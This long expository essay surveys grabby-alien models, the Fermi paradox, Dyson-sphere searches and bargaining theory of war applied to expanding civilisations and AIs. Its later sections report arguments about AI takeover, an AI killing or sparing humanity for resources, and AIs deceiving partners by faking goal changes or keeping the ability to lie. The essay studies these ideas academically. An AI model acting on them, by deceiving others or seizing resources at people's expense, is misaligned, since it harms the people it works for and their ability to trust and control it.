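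Kipping's remaining objection is that near-light speed works as an excuse for why we see no aliens, because no experiment could show that invisible aliens don't exist. The astronomer Avi Loeb adds that such speeds would require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answers that he inferred the high speed from data rather than assuming it, and that engineers will learn how fast ships can go long before anyone meets an alien. This answers Loeb's objection better than Kipping's, because the empty sky implies that any grabby aliens must be fast but fits equally well with there being none.

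Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, finds that the number of grabby civilisations we should expect depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers of some kind who actually exist. Cook gets about an 85% chance that there are no grabby civilisations in the part of the universe we could ever affect. Under the self-indication assumption, we favour theories on which more observers like us exist, and he becomes almost certain there are many.

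Even the first result reverses if planets around long-lived stars are definitely habitable. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson objects that Cook's starting assumptions nearly rule out that possibility. Cook assumes a median of about 10 billion years for the longest time a planet can stay habitable, whereas Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years. They agree on much of the mathematics, but nobody has shown whether a planet around a small red star can support advanced life.

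### The argument from silence

The physicist Michael Hart in 1975, and later Frank Tipler, drew the much simpler conclusion that no other technological civilisation has ever arisen in the galaxy. They reasoned that self-replicating probes could have crossed the galaxy many times over by now, and since none are here, nobody in the galaxy has ever launched them.

The last step assumes that at least one such civilisation would have launched probes. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that probes might avoid planets where intelligence was evolving, or that some civilisations might build machines to hunt other civilisations' probes. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reports later work by Duncan Forgan which found that hunters generally wouldn't reduce the number of probes much. Kipping also repeats the general objection that such replies need every civilisation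 to behave in the same way.

The silence is more surprising when we also consider other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If they had set out five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, they could have reached us from 388 million.

Kipping builds a model with only three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy produces a wave of expansion, the speed of the waves and the earliest date at which one can start. The fraction of the universe already filled is

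f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed and the starting date. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full today if one galaxy in a million has ever produced one. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Filling 99.9% takes only ten times the rate that fills half, so very few rates would leave the universe partly full.

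Kipping points out that this doesn't prove expanders are extraordinarily rare. In his model, observers like us can live only where no wave has arrived. We would find ourselves in an empty region even if 99.9% of the universe were full, so we can't infer from our existence alone how much of it is full. To learn more, we have to look for expanders that haven't reached us.

### Looking for their waste heat

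A civilisation that captures a star's light would have to release most of that energy as heat after using it, so a Dyson sphere should glow in the infrared. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) traces the idea to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who meant a swarm of collectors rather than a solid shell, which he knew would be unstable.

The same method works for whole galaxies. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that a search of about 100,000 galaxies had found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. *Stability of neutral and charged Dyson shells around Reissner-Nordstrom compact objects* (2026) notes that searches with three infrared space telescopes have not clearly detected a Dyson sphere or a galaxy-wide civilisation, and have only set upper limits on how common they can be.

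Some individual stars looked more promising at first, including seven small red ones that gave off too much infrared light. A Swedish-led project called Hephaistos picked them out in 2024 from a search of about five million stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report pointing the James Webb Space Telescope at two of the seven and finding that the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star, about one arcsecond away. The older telescope used in the search blurred together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it had recorded each star and galaxy as one object. The stars themselves showed no sign of excess heat.

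The project had estimated that this kind of accident would affect only a few candidates. That estimate covered the 200,000 stars that the older telescope detected at long infrared wavelengths, but some of them may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Other evidence, including faint radio signals, also points to background galaxies near several of the remaining five candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that galaxies explain all seven.

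None of this rules out smaller projects. An earlier Hephaistos search set only weak limits on partial Dyson spheres, because dust around young stars glows in much the same way. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could also spread without using galaxy-scale energy, and that waste-heat surveys would miss them. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would be an example. The searches are the strongest evidence against expanders that use nearly all the light of nearby galaxies, as an agent with an insatiable goal presumably would.

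### Why might the sky be quiet?

One explanation for the quiet sky is that hardly any other civilisations exist. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that much of the surprise at the silence comes from mishandling uncertainty. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for a series of factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins.

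Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give an example in which life has to pass nine tests, and the chance of passing each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for each test, a galaxy with 100 billion planets should have 100 with life, and an empty galaxy looks practically impossible. But if we draw the nine chances at random, sometimes several of them are very small, and about 21% of such galaxies are empty. Using realistic ranges for the real factors, they found a 53–99.6% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 39–85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. On this account, we can infer little from the silence about what civilisations want.

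Another explanation is that expanders exist but arrive soon after their light. An expander that starts a billion light-years away and travels at 99% of the speed of light arrives only about ten million years after the first light from its expansion. That may be the only period in which observers could see the expansion, because they might not exist after the expander arrives. This explanation is compatible with a very strong drive for resources, but it also implies that we should expect an unannounced arrival at some point.

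Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that civilisations might be waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible could therefore save its energy for the distant future and perform around 10³⁰ times more operations than it could now. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

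Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this assumes a computer can get rid of its waste entropy (roughly, disorder) only by sending it into the cold background of space. Today's universe has plenty of ordered matter that could absorb the entropy instead, one bit for each bit erased. That ratio doesn't improve as space cools, so waiting brings no such advantage. Even if it did, a civilisation hoarding energy would have reason to stop the stars from radiating it away. We see stars shining everywhere, which is hard to explain if any nearby civilisation is hoarding energy.

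Two other suggestions are that civilisations hide from one another out of fear, and that they tend to destroy themselves. Self-destruction explains the quiet sky less well if the cause is a machine that escapes its makers' control, because the machine could itself expand visibly. Olson, citing Omohundro and Bostrom, notes that even if most aliens had no interest in worldly gain, a single carelessly designed AI could start an expansion large enough to be among the most visible things in the universe.

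### How much the silence counts against the drive

A short calculation shows how much our conclusion about the drive for resources depends on the number of civilisations. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely: either the drive is strong and half of all technological civilisations expand visibly, or it is weak and only one in 10,000 does. Let q be the fraction that expands visibly, and let N be the expected number of civilisations that arose early enough and close enough for us to have seen their expansion by now if they had expanded.

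Some of the expanders among them would already be here. If their frontiers move at a fraction v of the speed of light, they have covered a fraction v of the distance that their light has, and so a fraction v³ of the volume. If we take it for granted that nobody has overrun us, only the remaining 1 − v³ could be visible in the sky. The chance of seeing none is then

P(quiet sky) = e^(−qN(1 − v³))

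Bayes' theorem turns these chances into a new probability for the strong drive, which started at 50%.

| Expected civilisations, N | Strong drive, if expanders move at 10% of light speed | Strong drive, if they move at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 46% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 18% |

If civilisations are rare, the quiet sky is almost no evidence about whether advanced agents have a drive to seek resources. If we would expect ten civilisations to have arisen and expansion is slow, the quiet sky almost rules out a strong drive. If expansion is fast, it is only weak evidence against a strong drive unless civilisations are very common.

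Nobody knows N to within a factor of 10,000. Suppose that expanders are slow and that N is equally likely to be 0.01 or 100. The silence then lowers the probability of a strong drive from 50% to 33%, and lowers the probability of a crowded universe by about the same amount. The probability of a strong drive would fall to 9% for someone who began 90% sure that the universe was crowded, but only to 47% for someone who began 90% sure that it was nearly empty. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's results are a reason to start closer to the second view, and so to treat the silence as at most modest evidence against the drive.

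All of this takes our existence for granted, whereas the self-indication assumption treats it as evidence. It favours universes where civilisations arise often, but also universes where expanders haven't yet displaced most of them. In Kipping's rough version, the number of observers like us is proportional to λe^(−kλ), assuming that observers and waves of expansion become more common together. This number is highest when kλ = 1, at which point expanders have already filled about 63% of the universe. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) also uses the self-indication assumption, to revise estimates of the fastest practical speed and of the chance that a civilisation like ours will expand. People who reason this way can conclude that expanders are probably on their way, even though the sky looks empty.

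## Why would two civilisations fight over resources when they could divide them?

Suppose two expanding civilisations of similar strength meet, and both want the region between them. A war would use up ships and energy and might ruin part of the region. If they could foresee the outcome, they could agree to it at once and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, took this to be the central puzzle about war. Leaders may fight because they are irrational or because their soldiers do the suffering, but Fearon asked why rational leaders who consider all the losses would ever fight. The same question applies to machines and aliens.

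### The bargaining range

Suppose civilisations A and B both want a region worth 100 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Together they expect only 80, so dividing the region peacefully leaves another 20 to share. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

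Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. If the whole region is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, A's share can lie anywhere between

p − c_A and p + c_B

The range of divisions that both sides would prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The deal need not be fair, since its terms depend on who would win. Neither side has to be kind or have modest aims to accept it. Two machines that each wanted every atom of the region would still do better by dividing it than by fighting, so wanting the same resources is not enough to cause a war.

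The calculation assumes that neither side's values make it prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share. The losses from fighting are also relative to the prize, so losing a thousand ships counts for more in a dispute over one star than in one over a galaxy.

Civilisations presumably have no galactic government over them, just as states have no world government. Fearon argues that this lack of a government, often given as the cause of war, explains why states are free to fight but not why they would choose a destructive fight over a deal. He looks for the specific obstacles that stop them from finding a deal or keeping it.

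### Hidden strength

One obstacle to a deal is that each side may overrate its chances of winning. Suppose A still thinks it would win with probability 0.6, but B gives itself a probability of 0.7. A won't accept less than 50 and B won't accept less than 60, so no split of 100 satisfies both.

Rational agents with the same evidence should agree on each side's chances of winning, so Fearon traces disagreements about those chances to evidence that only one side has. He also explains why that side might not share it, even when sharing might prevent a war. His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing how Japan planned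 to attack would have helped Russia defeat it.

A civilisation could face the same difficulty. Suppose B has found a flaw that lets it disable A's probes. Proving this would earn B better terms but would also show A what to repair. A can't easily find out for itself, because a telescope 500 light-years away shows B's territory as it was 500 years ago and may not show its weapons at all.

War can also result when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A thinks a war is equally likely to cost B 10 or 35. To avoid war, B would let A have up to 70 in the first case and up to 95 in the second. If A demands 70, it is certain to get it. If A demands 95, it is equally likely to get 95 or a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 72.5. So A makes the larger demand and accepts a 50% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it loses nothing by saying so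 and would say so in either case. Fearon proves that such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk in a game of this kind, provided A chooses one definite demand after each announcement.

Better information would remove these causes of war, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that they can't be the whole explanation. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. It went to war after becoming more confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. Many civil wars also continue for years after each side has learned how strong the other is. Powell therefore looks for causes of war that remain even when both sides are fully informed.

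### Goods that cannot be divided

Some goods lose their value if divided. Fearon mentions the throne of Spain, and a dispute over that throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Two civilisations might each want sole control of the black hole at the centre of a galaxy, or hold the same planet sacred. Such cases are probably exceptions among resource-seekers, since matter and energy are easy to divide.

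The two sides could share even a single object by taking turns, or one could compensate the other with something else. They could also hold a lottery, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. If the black hole is worth 100 and A has a 60% chance of winning the draw, A can expect 60 and B 40, which is 10 more than each could expect from war.

If B loses the draw, it gets nothing but could still expect 30 from a war, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Powell concludes that disputes over indivisible goods are really an example of a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it later.

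### A rival that is growing stronger

The most important commitment problem involves a change in relative strength. In Powell's model, two sides divide a region's output in every period, forever. The winner of a war gets the whole region, but the war permanently destroys a fraction d of the region's output.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning now, but B is growing. Let d be 0.2, so that 80 of every 100 units of output would survive a war. If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units per period. If it waits, it will later have to give B at least as much as B could get by fighting. The table shows the most that A could then keep.

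| A's chance of winning later | A's expected output if it fights now | Most A can keep if it waits | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 60 | Wait |
| 40% | 48 | 52 | Wait |
| 30% | 48 | 44 | Fight |

In the last case, B would gladly promise A more than 48 units for ever to avoid being attacked now. But once B is stronger, it will do better by breaking the promise, and A knows this. B could give A the entire output in the present period, but to a patient A one good period hardly matters. If Δ is the fall in A's chance of winning, a sufficiently patient A will fight when

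Δ(1 − d) > d

If d is 0.2, A fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. This holds even if A doesn't expect B to attack later because, as Fearon explains, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

War does permanent damage in Powell's model, but in Fearon's earlier model it has a one-off cost, and the rising side makes all the demands. Suppose both sides value next year's output at 99% of this year's, and a war would cost the declining side as much as ten years of the region's entire output. By Fearon's formula, the declining side would still attack to prevent its rival's chance of winning from rising from 40% to 41% next year. This extreme result depends partly on the rising side later keeping everything saved by avoiding war, but it shows why a very patient civilisation might not be deterred by losses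 it could recover in a few centuries.

A rising civilisation can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, a practice called compensation. Similarly, B might let A build a new energy collector for each one B builds.

Distance rules out some preventive wars. The robots Armstrong and Sandberg propose would need only 31 years to turn Mercury into solar collectors. A rival 50 light-years away would not see the work begin until after it had finished. A slower change, such as the settlement of a thousand nearby systems, would leave time for a preventive war. But if fleets and treaties take centuries to arrive, even slow growth could shift the balance of power considerably before either side could act again.

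### Territory that changes the balance

A concession can make a rival stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one of the main reasons was that the Finns didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which both sides had wanted to avoid.

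Powell reports Fearon's later finding that concessions need not lead to war in this way. If each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the weaker side keeps giving ground and the two never fight. War requires a sudden jump in the odds, such as might come from handing over a mountain pass. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, which is again 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. Two civilisations could therefore trade ordinary star systems one at a time with little risk of war, but a system that held most of a region's launchers would be riskier to trade.

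### The cost of guarding a border

Powell adds that even without any change in strength, two sides may go to war to avoid having to arm themselves forever to deter each other. In the example of the region worth 100, if the two sides split it 60 to 40 but each has to spend 15 on defence, A is left with 45 and B with 25. War would give them 50 and 30 on average, so both would rather fight once and be rid of the expense.

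In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinitely deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Two civilisations that divided resources might likewise have to guard their border for billions of years. Both would gain by disarming, but each would have to be sure that the other had disarmed too.

### Would advanced agents make better deals?

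States can't let rivals inspect their leaders' minds, but Clifton suggests that artificial agents could do something close to it. Each could make a copy of itself and let the other examine the copy. If full disclosure would expose a dangerous weakness, the copies could inspect each other in private and send back only what the two sides needed to reach a deal. B could then prove how likely it was to win without revealing the flaw in A's probes.

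An agent can be worse off for being able to prove what it says. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the agent is known to be unable to lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers will take silence as a sign of weakness and destroy the castle. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, attackers will stay unsure and only raid the fields. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 3 when the fields are raided, the honest agent loses 5 on average and the one that can lie loses 3, so the agent would do better to keep attackers unsure.

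Advanced agents might also be able to make promises binding by changing what they want, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its word. Miller and colleagues explain why this could help. Suppose an AI offers Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she treats it badly. If the AI first alters itself so that it would hate to break the promise, she can trust it, and the AI gets more of what it originally wanted. This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and others can see at least some of its goals.

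An ordinary reputation is less useful when an agent can change its goals, because an agent caught cheating could rewrite itself and start again. But an agent that could easily make itself trustworthy and chose not to would look suspicious.

Each side can also make its commitment depend on the other's. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes AIs that appoint subagents bound to instructions others can audit. One such instruction might be to cooperate if and only if the other side is committed to the same strategy. If both sides could do this reliably, a rising civilisation could make commitments that would still bind it once it was stronger, and the reason Powell gives for attacking it would disappear.

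### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a more radical solution, in which AIs merge. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which creates new problems in managing the combined firm. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of theirs and handing over everything they owned to it. They would need to check only that they had built it correctly, which Dai thought much easier than checking the code of an existing AI. He inferred that a whole society of AIs might merge into one.

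The weights would presumably reflect what each side could get by fighting. But a weighted average doesn't guarantee that both goals get a share. Suppose one partner wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and they weight the two equally. If a tonne of metal makes 100 paperclips or 101 thumbtacks, the new AI will make only thumbtacks. To avoid this, the partners would have to agree on a more complicated goal or give each product a fixed share of the metal.

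Dai also argues, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into a single rational AI, yet willing to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory. Merging may also be harder for machines whose goals are spread through a neural network, because they may have no explicit utility functions to average. Such machines could still try to design a successor together, but they would have to judge whether its behaviour reflected their compromise.

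Even a successful merger might not protect the original goals for long. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each changing its goals to value both products equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace would outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser now opposes its original goal, although each deal was sensible when it was made. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that its original goal would reject, but that might have made its first partner trust it less.

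### Faked evidence and slow messages

An agent gains most if others believe it has changed its goals when it hasn't. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that does change its goals, but first hides a virus that will later restore the old ones. Its partners would have to search for such tricks, and so would the AI itself, because once changed it would want to keep its new goals. Suspicion and searching would use up some of what the deal was supposed to save.

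Miller and colleagues expect an agent spread over many light-years to leak more evidence of its goals, because it has to keep its code in many places and can't easily coordinate a lie. But its size makes a sincere change of goals harder to prove. If a civilisation 1,000 light-years across adopts a new goal at one edge, the far side can't hear of it for 1,000 years, and a neighbour there might be dealing with the old goals all that time.

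Bargaining would be slow too. Two civilisations 100 light-years apart would wait 200 years for a reply to each offer. They could send copies of their negotiators to meet halfway, but the copies' knowledge of home would be at least 50 years old when they arrived, and any agreement would take another 50 years to reach home. Long-lived civilisations could put up with the wait if the balance of strength changed slowly, but if it could change within decades, a deal might be out of date before it took effect.

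Clifton doubts that better technology would remove these problems entirely. A civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of its behaviour. Early AI systems might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Even if perfect openness and perfect commitment would bring peace, a partial improvement could make things worse, for example by encouraging agents to carry out more of their threats.

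### Commitments made too early

Agents that can bind themselves may be tempted to do so first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will often be in this position. They will threaten others whenever they expect to gain from it, and give in to threats whenever resisting would be worse. Each therefore has reason to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to. If both commit to not yielding, they end up in conflict, just as two drivers crash if they throw away their steering wheels at the same time.

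In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness slightly differently. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demand unreasonable, and their earlier commitments lock them into all-out war.

In the example of the region worth 100, the disagreement that leads to war could be small. Suppose A already occupies systems worth 60, which no treaty could make it give up. B would rather fight than let A have more than 70, so a peaceful split must give A between 60 and 70. One standard rule, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war. It gives A 60, so each side gains 10. Another rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain over war from a peaceful split. That is 20 for A and 10 for B, so A gets about 63.3.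 If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they will fight a war that loses them 20 in total over a difference of about 3.3.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who saw this coming might act before they had thought enough, because they would want to think longer but also to commit before anyone else did. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. Clifton offers a partial remedy, in which agents commit in advance to a second bargaining procedure in case their first commitments clash, and to a third in case the second ones do. This would help only if both sides had included such a procedure before they met.

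### Attack and defence between the stars

The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war depends on how much they would lose by fighting, and so partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Fearon distinguishes several kinds of advantage. If the only advantage is that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the range narrows. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, cautious states may become less willing to fight. The most dangerous case is when whoever attacks first is more likely to win.

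Suppose A wins the region with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.5 if B does, and war still costs each side 10. A can expect 65 from a surprise attack, so it won't settle for less. B can expect 40 from one, so it won't let A have more than 60. Some splits would still leave both sides better off than war, but under any of them at least one side would gain more by attacking first. In general, no peaceful split is self-enforcing if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war as a share of the region's value, which here is 20%.

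Distance seems to favour defenders against an invasion, because the attacker has to carry its forces between the stars while the defender can draw on a whole planetary system. Omohundro argues that hard problems are easier to set than to solve, which would also favour defenders if they can use this difference to hide their energy or lock it away.

Attackers have the advantage if they only want to destroy. If Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probe hit a planet at 80% of the speed of light, it would release as much energy as about 215,000 megatons of TNT, over 4,000 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. From ten light-years away, it would arrive only two and a half years after the light from its launch.

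Such a weapon would ruin a living planet, so an attacker who wanted to settle there would lose much of what it was fighting for. A machine that wanted raw matter would lose much less, because rubble contains the same atoms. Its main losses would be those it suffered in the war, including from the survivors' retaliation. A civilisation spread over many star systems would be hard to destroy in one blow, so a rival of similar strength would have to expect retaliation. Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage therefore depends on what the attacker wants, how widely the defender has spread, and weapons that nobody has built.

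Some simulations leave out bargaining. In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer simulate a galaxy of 200 habitable planets. Whenever settlers reach a planet that another civilisation occupies, the program works out who wins a battle. Only the settlers who have arrived attack, and a fixed share of the planet's population defends it. Each side's fighting effectiveness depends on its technology.

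The battles follow the engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations, in which a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. In one example, 2,000 fighters beat 3,000 because each is three times as effective as an opponent, but the winners still lose half their force. Settlers outnumbered ten to one would need to be more than a hundred times as effective as the defenders to win.

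Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer intend the battles to represent disputes of every kind, which they acknowledge is a strong simplification. Their results can't show whether real civilisations would fight, because every contact in the model leads to a contest that one side wins outright. Some runs still end in coexistence. Two civilisations that start at similar times may each take about half the galaxy. When one starts earlier, it sometimes wipes out the other and sometimes leaves it a few planets. The younger civilisation survives in those runs without any treaty, because the older one's planets have used up their limited number of expeditions or have no suitable targets nearby.

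## Would a far stronger civilisation spare a weaker one?

When two civilisations are about equally strong, each can do serious damage to the other in a war, so both have a reason to bargain. A much stronger civilisation may have a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it can take what it wants whatever the other side does. In Fearon's model, a side that is certain to win will accept no less than the value of the whole disputed region minus its own losses from fighting. If those losses equal a hundredth of the region's value, the weaker side can keep at most a hundredth. As conquest becomes easier, that share shrinks towards nothing, and the weaker side has to rely on something other than its ability to fight.

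Some writers think trade would be enough reason for a far stronger civilisation to spare a weaker one. Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because they would profit from it, and Waser makes a similar case for cooperation.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a machine to spare humanity only if it is not much stronger than all of humanity together, because trade would then probably be its easiest way to get resources from people. Even if resources are as plentiful elsewhere as Tipler says, a machine with a decisive advantage could cover the Earth with robotic laboratories, and would do so if that yielded far more than trade.

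### Trade with someone who could rob you

Hall's argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
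|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster, but it gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. So Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and swaps 15 of the hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Each country ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and both save time.

Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but the example leaves out how much time Freedonia could save by invading. If Freedonia could make its own food in 20 hours on Sylvania's land, invading took no effort, and Freedonia cared only about its own hours, it would invade. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the inhabitants' land.

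Even if the stronger side never stole anything, the weaker one might not earn enough to live on. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in fees.

But Alice would never pay more than $500 for the job. If Betty needed $600 an hour to cover her food and rent, she couldn't live on it, even though both women gain from the deal. And if Alice could make copies of herself that cost $10 an hour to run, a copy could do the return for $5, and Betty would have to charge less than that. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about horses. Comparative advantage rests on the assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist, but once there were cars, giving a horse enough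 hay to live on wasn't always profitable.

### The price of leaving Earth alone

If trade wouldn't protect a weaker civilisation, perhaps the stronger one would spare it because doing so would cost so little. The Sun shines equally in all directions, and Earth intercepts a small disc of that light. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

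Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and orbits about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. The full swarm would collect as much energy in about a seventieth of a second as Earth receives from the Sun in a year.

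Keeping people alive without their planet would take even less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would be enough for everyone. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

Sparing Earth would also delay a machine, because an industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate that people need. In the discussion under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers this delay much more important than the lost sunlight. He guesses it would be closer to a month than a year.

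Distant galaxies are receding, so a delay permanently reduces what an expander can reach. If it travels at nearly the speed of light, a month's delay shortens its reach by a twelfth of a light-year, out of a maximum that Olson puts at about 16.7 billion light-years. The volume it can claim shrinks by three times the proportional loss in distance, or about 1.5 parts in a hundred billion. This fits Christiano's estimate that killing humanity would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

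### Is so small a price enough?

Yudkowsky compares asking a machine to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion, for $77. The two requests are for the same share of the total. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't spend $77 on a goal he doesn't care about, and if he paid for every possible project of that size, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them. A machine with no interest in people would have no reason to leave them sunlight, however large the solar system, while one that was fond of them could keep them alive even in a small one.

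Soares gives further reasons why a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival, and he thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to guard against this for ever. Being useful would not protect people either. Humans keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful, but an advanced machine could rearrange human atoms into a better trading partner.

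One participant in the discussion replies that guarding people would be easy, because even several superintelligent police officers per human would use little energy compared with the human's own body.

Christiano objects more broadly that indifference is the wrong case to worry about, because when so little is at stake, even a very slight preference about whether people live will matter more to the AI than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would give up far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens or treat fictional characters well. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, and sees no good reason to be confident that these won't include a preference for leaving people alive.

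He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly for other reasons. AIs at war with one another might seize the nearest resources because being a few days faster could decide who won. A weaker AI might kill people during the takeover because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. An AI might also slightly dislike humans, or slightly prefer Earth as the site for a giant data centre, and either would be reason enough to kill people.

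Soares answers that his essay is only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace humans with an improved imitation. Similarly, people who decided to preserve nature might change it a great deal, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

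The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a machine's slight concern would be for existing people or for humanlike minds in general. Suppose a machine values the survival of existing people at a fraction w of everything it could do with the Sun's energy. If sparing them means losing only sunlight, it will do so whenever w is above 4.5 parts in ten billion, a very low threshold. But if it values humanlike minds in general, it may instead use that sunlight to run many more of them on computers.

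Christiano gives good reasons to doubt that an AI would certainly kill people for their resources. Neither he nor Soares can show how often AI systems would have the kind of concern for people that would lead them to spare us. Another participant in the discussion first put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over at 50%, and later lowered it to about 20%.

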